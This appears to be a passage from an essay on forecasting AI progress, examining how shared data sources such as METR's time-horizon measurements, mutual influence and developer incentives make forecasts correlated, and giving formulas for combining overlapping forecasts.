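
Analysts can measure r only where they know the outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of different language models. It concludes that consulting three of them is equivalent to having about 1.3 independent forecasts, although the formula above gives 1.2. For dates of human-level AI, there are no errors to compare yet, so the modeller has to guess r from what the forecasters read and measured.

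### Where "four months" comes from

In 2026, Anthropic, the AI Futures Project and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each said that the time horizon of leading AI systems was doubling about every four months. A modeller who found all three statements might think that a company, a nonprofit and a government had each confirmed the number.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. According to a footnote, AISI calculated this from METR's results at 80% success, leaving out Claude Mythos Preview, and including it gives 4 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "roughly every four months", with a footnote on METR's measure. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the current doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5, both down from 5.5. They lowered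 their estimates because METR's revised series was faster, newly tested AI systems had kept up with the fast trend, and they had analysed the existing data further.

All three organisations had therefore read the same measurements. Their agreement makes an arithmetic error somewhat less likely, but it is no evidence that METR's tasks are sound. The agreement also depends on which part of the series they used. Anthropic illustrates its figure with Claude models that managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, 90-minute tasks a year later and 12-hour tasks a year after that. Those lengths doubled every 3.2 months over the two years, and the doubling time is four months only if the second year is taken alone.

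Some independent evidence exists. AISI has its own set of cybersecurity tasks. It timed human experts on over a third of them and estimated the times for the rest. In February 2026, these tasks gave a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, and leaving out any one AI system kept the result between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method to hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

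| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Who did the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 4 months | ×8 | METR |
| AISI, software | 4.2 months | ×7.2 | METR |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 4.5 months | ×6.3 to ×8 | METR |
| AISI, cybersecurity | 4.7 months | ×5.9 | AISI |
| Lyptus Research, cybersecurity | 5.7 months | ×4.3 | Lyptus Research |

The bottom two rows are stronger evidence than the other agreement because a fault in METR's software tasks would not affect them. They still aren't fully independent, since both apply the time-horizon method to hacking and the AI systems come from the same few companies. AISI's figure also isn't settled, because its estimate was 8 months as recently as November 2025, and two newer systems then progressed faster than its 4.7-month trend. The evidence gives decent support for a doubling time of four to six months in recent years, but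 hardly any for exactly four. Over two years, doubling every 4 months gives 64-fold growth, compared with 19-fold for doubling every 5.7 months.

### RAND's independent methods

Sarma and colleagues report that forecast dates for AGI have moved earlier across "multiple independent forecasting approaches", and argue that this consistency strengthens the signal. They cite the 13-year shift in AI Impacts' survey, the Metaculus median, which moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and compute-based models, which now give about 2030 instead of 2040. In their table of signals, they give the shift the top rating for robustness, which they define as consistency and independence.

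Forecasters who follow different procedures can still react to the same events. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Sarma and colleagues themselves note that prediction markets often move to earlier dates after major AI releases. The compute models have the best claim to independence, since part of their revision comes from measured growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. But about half of the shift in Crox's rerun of Davidson's model came from his judgement of existing AI, which draws on the same systems the survey respondents had seen.

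The difference affects how far a reader should change her mind. Suppose a method is twice as likely to give an earlier date if AGI is closer than people thought as it would be otherwise. Three independent shifts would multiply the odds that AGI is closer by 2³ = 8, while three reactions to one chatbot would multiply them by only 2. The right factor is probably somewhere between 2 and 8, so "consistent" would have been a safer word than "independent".

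If the new systems really were evidence of faster progress, all the forecasters were right to respond. The modeller should respond too, but should count that evidence only once, however many forecasts reflect it. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge later in their report that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. They also cite "an independent European policy assessment reviewing the same evidence", which found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. RAND published both the report and the assessment. A new team can check how others interpreted the evidence, but if the evidence is misleading, the new team will probably reach wrong conclusions too.

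### Forecasters who read one another

Forecasters also influence each other directly. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) studies this with a model in which experts see some of their colleagues' forecasts before reporting their own. Suppose three people privately expect AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2050. The first publishes 2030. The second averages that with her own view and publishes 2035. The third averages both published dates with his own and publishes 2038.

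The published dates average 2034, while the private ones average 2040. The first person to give a date has received two-thirds of the weight. The range has also shrunk from 20 years to eight, so the group looks more certain, though nobody has learned anything about AI. Each person behaved sensibly, but the modeller is wrong to average their answers as if they were independent.

This kind of influence is easy to find in AI forecasting. Kwa, the METR researcher, published a timelines model with only eight parameters, which predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which relied on METR's time horizons. Agreement between the two models would therefore be little evidence that their shared structure is right. As *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains, the AI Futures Project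 has since added evidence from staff productivity and company revenue, which makes its forecasts less dependent on METR's series.

AI Futures Project also gives a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expect automated AI research even sooner than it does. It reasons that if nobody at the companies thought AI could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some people there thinking so must count slightly in favour. This reasoning is fair, but a modeller who then cites the companies and the project as two sources counts the companies' opinion twice.

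Tournament rules can increase the overlap. The XPT rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range answers, so anyone with unusual evidence about 2100 had a reason to leave it out of their forecast unless they could persuade the others.

AI systems may become the largest shared source. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* warns that people may become less independent as they use AI tools in their forecasting. On the paper's questions, the Metaculus community was still much more accurate than the best language model, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161. Analysts already use language models to summarise the field, and the models wrote most of the first drafts of RAND's report. Sarma and colleagues checked the facts and citations and saw no sign of systematic bias, but they mention that all the models may share blind spots.

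### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can also come true because people act on it. Moore's law, roughly the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, became a target for the chip industry. The US Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so companies could plan equipment and research around the same schedule. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because firms expected to fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it.

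The law's long success is therefore weaker evidence for trend extrapolation than it seems, since the trend lasted partly because an industry organised itself to continue it. Forecasts of spending on AI could sustain themselves in the same way. If every large developer expects its rivals to triple their spending, each may triple its own to keep up, which would make the forecast accurate even if the first person to make it was guessing. A modeller can use such a forecast, but should ask what would happen if investors stopped believing it.

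A forecast can also prompt action that prevents what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and they call for an industry-wide pause because of that forecast. If companies agree to a pause, 2027 will pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and the forecast will look wrong to anyone who has forgotten the assumption.

### Forecasters with a stake

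The formula for the effective number assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. Shared interests can push a whole group's forecasts in one direction, and even an exact count of the independent forecasters won't correct that bias.

AI developers are an obvious example of forecasters with a stake in what they predict. Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, and it raises money from investors who want to hear that such systems are close. The direction of the bias isn't always clear, because a developer that fears regulation may prefer to make modest forecasts.

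It helps to look for statements that go against the speaker's interest. Anthropic says its eightfold increase in code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was a fourfold gain in output from AI, but Anthropic says it expects the true gain was somewhat lower. These caveats are more believable than the headline numbers because the company had no commercial reason to include them. The developer's motives matter much less when outsiders can check the claim, as they can with METR's published horizons.

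Money can also affect the measurements that forecasters rely on. OpenAI funded the development of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems weren't told, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. But the AI Digest's readers and the LEAP panel all forecast FrontierMath scores, so inflated results from one developer would cause errors in every forecast that started from them. A modeller can reduce the risk by checking whether developers without access made similar progress.

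Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote on AI answers, but released a substantially different version to the public. Anyone who extrapolated the leaderboard's trend would have included a system the public couldn't use.

### Combining forecasts that overlap

The most useful step is to ask forecasters what they used. A short form could cover which datasets they relied on, which published forecasts they had seen, and what they would have answered without those forecasts. AISI's footnote gives this information in three sentences. Without it, the modeller has to trace each number back to its origin, as with the citation chains behind estimates of data-centre energy use.

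Once the sources are known, forecasts that share a source can be grouped. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) discusses the concern that a plain average counts shared information too many times. If four forecasts use METR's data and one uses AISI's, a plain average gives METR's data 80% of the weight. Averaging the four first, and then averaging the result with the fifth, gives each source half the weight.

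For two estimates, a modeller who knows their standard errors, a and b, and the correlation between them can calculate the weights that make the combined error smallest. The weight on the estimate with standard error a is

w = (b² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab),

and the other estimate gets 1 − w. Suppose one analyst puts a doubling time at 4 months with a standard error of 1, and another puts it at 6 months with a standard error of 1.5.

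| Correlation of errors | Weight on 4 months | Combined estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 4.6 months | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 4.3 months | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 124% | 3.5 months | 0.98 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the estimate of 6 months adds almost nothing, lowering the standard error only from 1 to 0.98. At 0.8 it gets a negative weight, and the combined answer falls outside both estimates. This happens because the less accurate analyst exaggerates whatever error the two share. If her figure is the higher one, the shared error has probably pushed both figures up, so the combined answer is lower than either. This adjustment depends on knowing the correlation precisely, which nobody does for AI forecasts, so it is wiser to cap the more accurate estimate's weight at 100%.

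If the two estimates are equally accurate, the formula weights them equally whatever their correlation. Correlation then affects only how certain the modeller should be. That is one reason to start with a simple average. Another is that simple averages have often improved accuracy dramatically, according to Clemen (1989), which reviewed two decades of research and found almost unanimous evidence that combining forecasts makes them more accurate.

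When there is time to collect another forecast, using a different source may help more than using a better forecaster. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* finds that the most accurate type of forecaster should be in the majority in a small group, but that the type whose members' errors overlap least should dominate a large one. In the earlier example, five forecasts of AGI had a combined standard error of 8.2 years. A sixth of the same kind would barely lower it, but an independent forecast would lower it to 7.2 years, even with a standard error of 15 years, 50% larger than any of the others'.

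Probabilities can be combined by averaging them directly or by averaging their log-odds, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 2% chance and another gives it 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives 26%. Averaging the log-odds is equivalent to converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), taking the geometric mean, and converting the result back to a probability. Here the odds are 1/49 and 1, their geometric mean is 1/7, and the combined probability is 12.5%. For forecasts of 40% and 60%, both methods give 50%.

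Averaging probabilities lets the highest answer dominate when the others are tiny. Averaging log-odds can give a very low answer too much influence, since a single answer of 0.001% would pull an answer of 50% down to 0.3%. That seems unwise, given that a change of format once moved the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000. A modeller who needs a probability of disaster should calculate both averages and explain any large gap between them.

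Neither average accounts for forecasters having separate evidence. If five people start from even odds and each moves to 70% for independent reasons, their combined evidence supports a probability above 70%. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) works out how far above. For equally reliable and well-calibrated experts, the calculation amounts to multiplying the average log-odds by the effective number of forecasts. Five forecasts of 70% justify 98.6% if they are independent, 78% if r = 0.6, and 70% if all five people relied on the same article.

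More elaborate methods estimate who holds which information. In tests described in *Partial Information Framework* (2015), one such method improved on averaging log-odds by 17% to 21% when much of the uncertainty about an event had gone, but by only about 2% when the event was still very uncertain. Most long-range AI questions are very uncertain, so the extra effort probably isn't worthwhile.

Often the best choice is to keep the forecasts separate, because a blended date can hide differences that affect a decision. Starting from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, a model would reach tasks of one working month in about May 2027 with a doubling time of 4 months, August 2027 with 4.7, and December 2027 with 5.7. If a government needs a safeguard in place before then, and the safeguard would be ready in September 2027, it would arrive in time only if the source with the 5.7-month doubling time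 is right.

### Deferring to outside forecasts or trusting a model

Suppose a modeller has done all this, and her detailed model still disagrees with the outside forecasts. One reason to defer to them is that averaged forecasts have a good record. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) finds that the combined forecasts of professional economists missed by about 20%, compared with 31% for a standard statistical algorithm. The best individual in each contest missed by 15%, but nobody could have known in advance who that would be. A modeller also works alone or in a small team, and is naturally attached to work that took months. The forecasters who disagree with her may have noticed something her equations leave out.

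The best argument against deferring to the average AI forecast is that forecasters of transformative AI can't check their accuracy the way economists can. Economists forecast the same indicators every quarter and soon learn how wrong they were. The AI forecasters' errors may also overlap so much that their average is no more informative than one or two independent forecasts. Deference can become circular too, because if everyone moves towards the average, it stops reflecting new evidence and the next modeller defers to a number that nobody has worked out.

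The case for trusting a detailed model is that it can use specific evidence and shows where each number came from. When Epoch AI measured much faster algorithmic progress, anyone could put the new rate into Cotra's model and see the date change, which isn't possible with a panel's median. A model can also keep its assumptions consistent, whereas the superforecasters' median gave transformative AI a higher chance by 2070 than by 2100.

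However, an explicit model can still be badly wrong. The AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's report implied a few months later. A defender could answer that the builders discovered the problem only because their model gave a specific number. That does help them learn, but it doesn't make the model's current forecast more accurate than the crowd's.

How far the modeller should move her estimate toward the outside forecasts therefore depends mainly on what she knows that the forecasters didn't. In 2023, someone who had seen Epoch AI's estimate of a $60 million training run had a good reason to ignore the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024, but merely having built a more complicated model of spending would not have been a good reason. If the modeller can't point to any evidence the outside forecasters lacked, her model deserves about as much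 weight as the forecast of any equally careful person who used the same data.
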